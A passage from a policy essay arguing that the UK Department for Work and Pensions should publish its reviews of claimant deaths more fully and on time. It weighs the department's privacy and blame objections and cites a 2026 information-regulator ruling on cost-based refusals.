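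Finally, the agency should publish what it will change, who is responsible and by what date, and later report whether the change worked. DWP's summaries list actions and outcomes but give few dates, so readers cannot tell how long a danger lasted. DWP has also published the summaries late. In July 2025 Timms wrote to Abrahams that those for 2020 to 2022 would be out by the end of November, but they appeared in January 2026. The first set, covering 2022-23, came out only after the Disability News Service had sought the information for more than a year and a half and taken the case to a tribunal, according to Black Triangle Campaign's *DWP publishes parts of secret reports that show fatal errors*.

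### Privacy and blame

DWP says it cannot publish its reviews in full because readers could identify people from them, and because some claimants kept things from their families. This is a fair concern. British data protection law covers only the living, but a duty of confidence can continue after death, and a file may contain information about relatives and neighbours.

Most of what the public needs to know is not private. An agency can describe the rule that failed, how many people it affected and when it was fixed without mentioning anyone's diagnosis. It can show relatives a fuller account after removing anything the person had asked it to keep from them. It could also ask claimants whom it may speak to if they die.

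DWP has cited cost as well as privacy as a reason for withholding information. In July 2026 the information regulator ruled that the department could not use the cost of searching as grounds for refusing to say whether it held certain information about its reviews, according to ICO's *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)* (2026). The ruling required DWP to say whether it had the information, but not to release it.

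The other objection is that publication encourages blame. DWP says its reviews are for learning, not for finding fault, and employees who fear punishment will be less willing to report a mistake or refer a case. Leaving their names out of published reviews would address most of this concern, and the agency can deal with any misconduct separately. Senior officials should have less protection. If a director learns from a review that a process is dangerous and leaves it unchanged, the next report should give their post and the date they received the warning.
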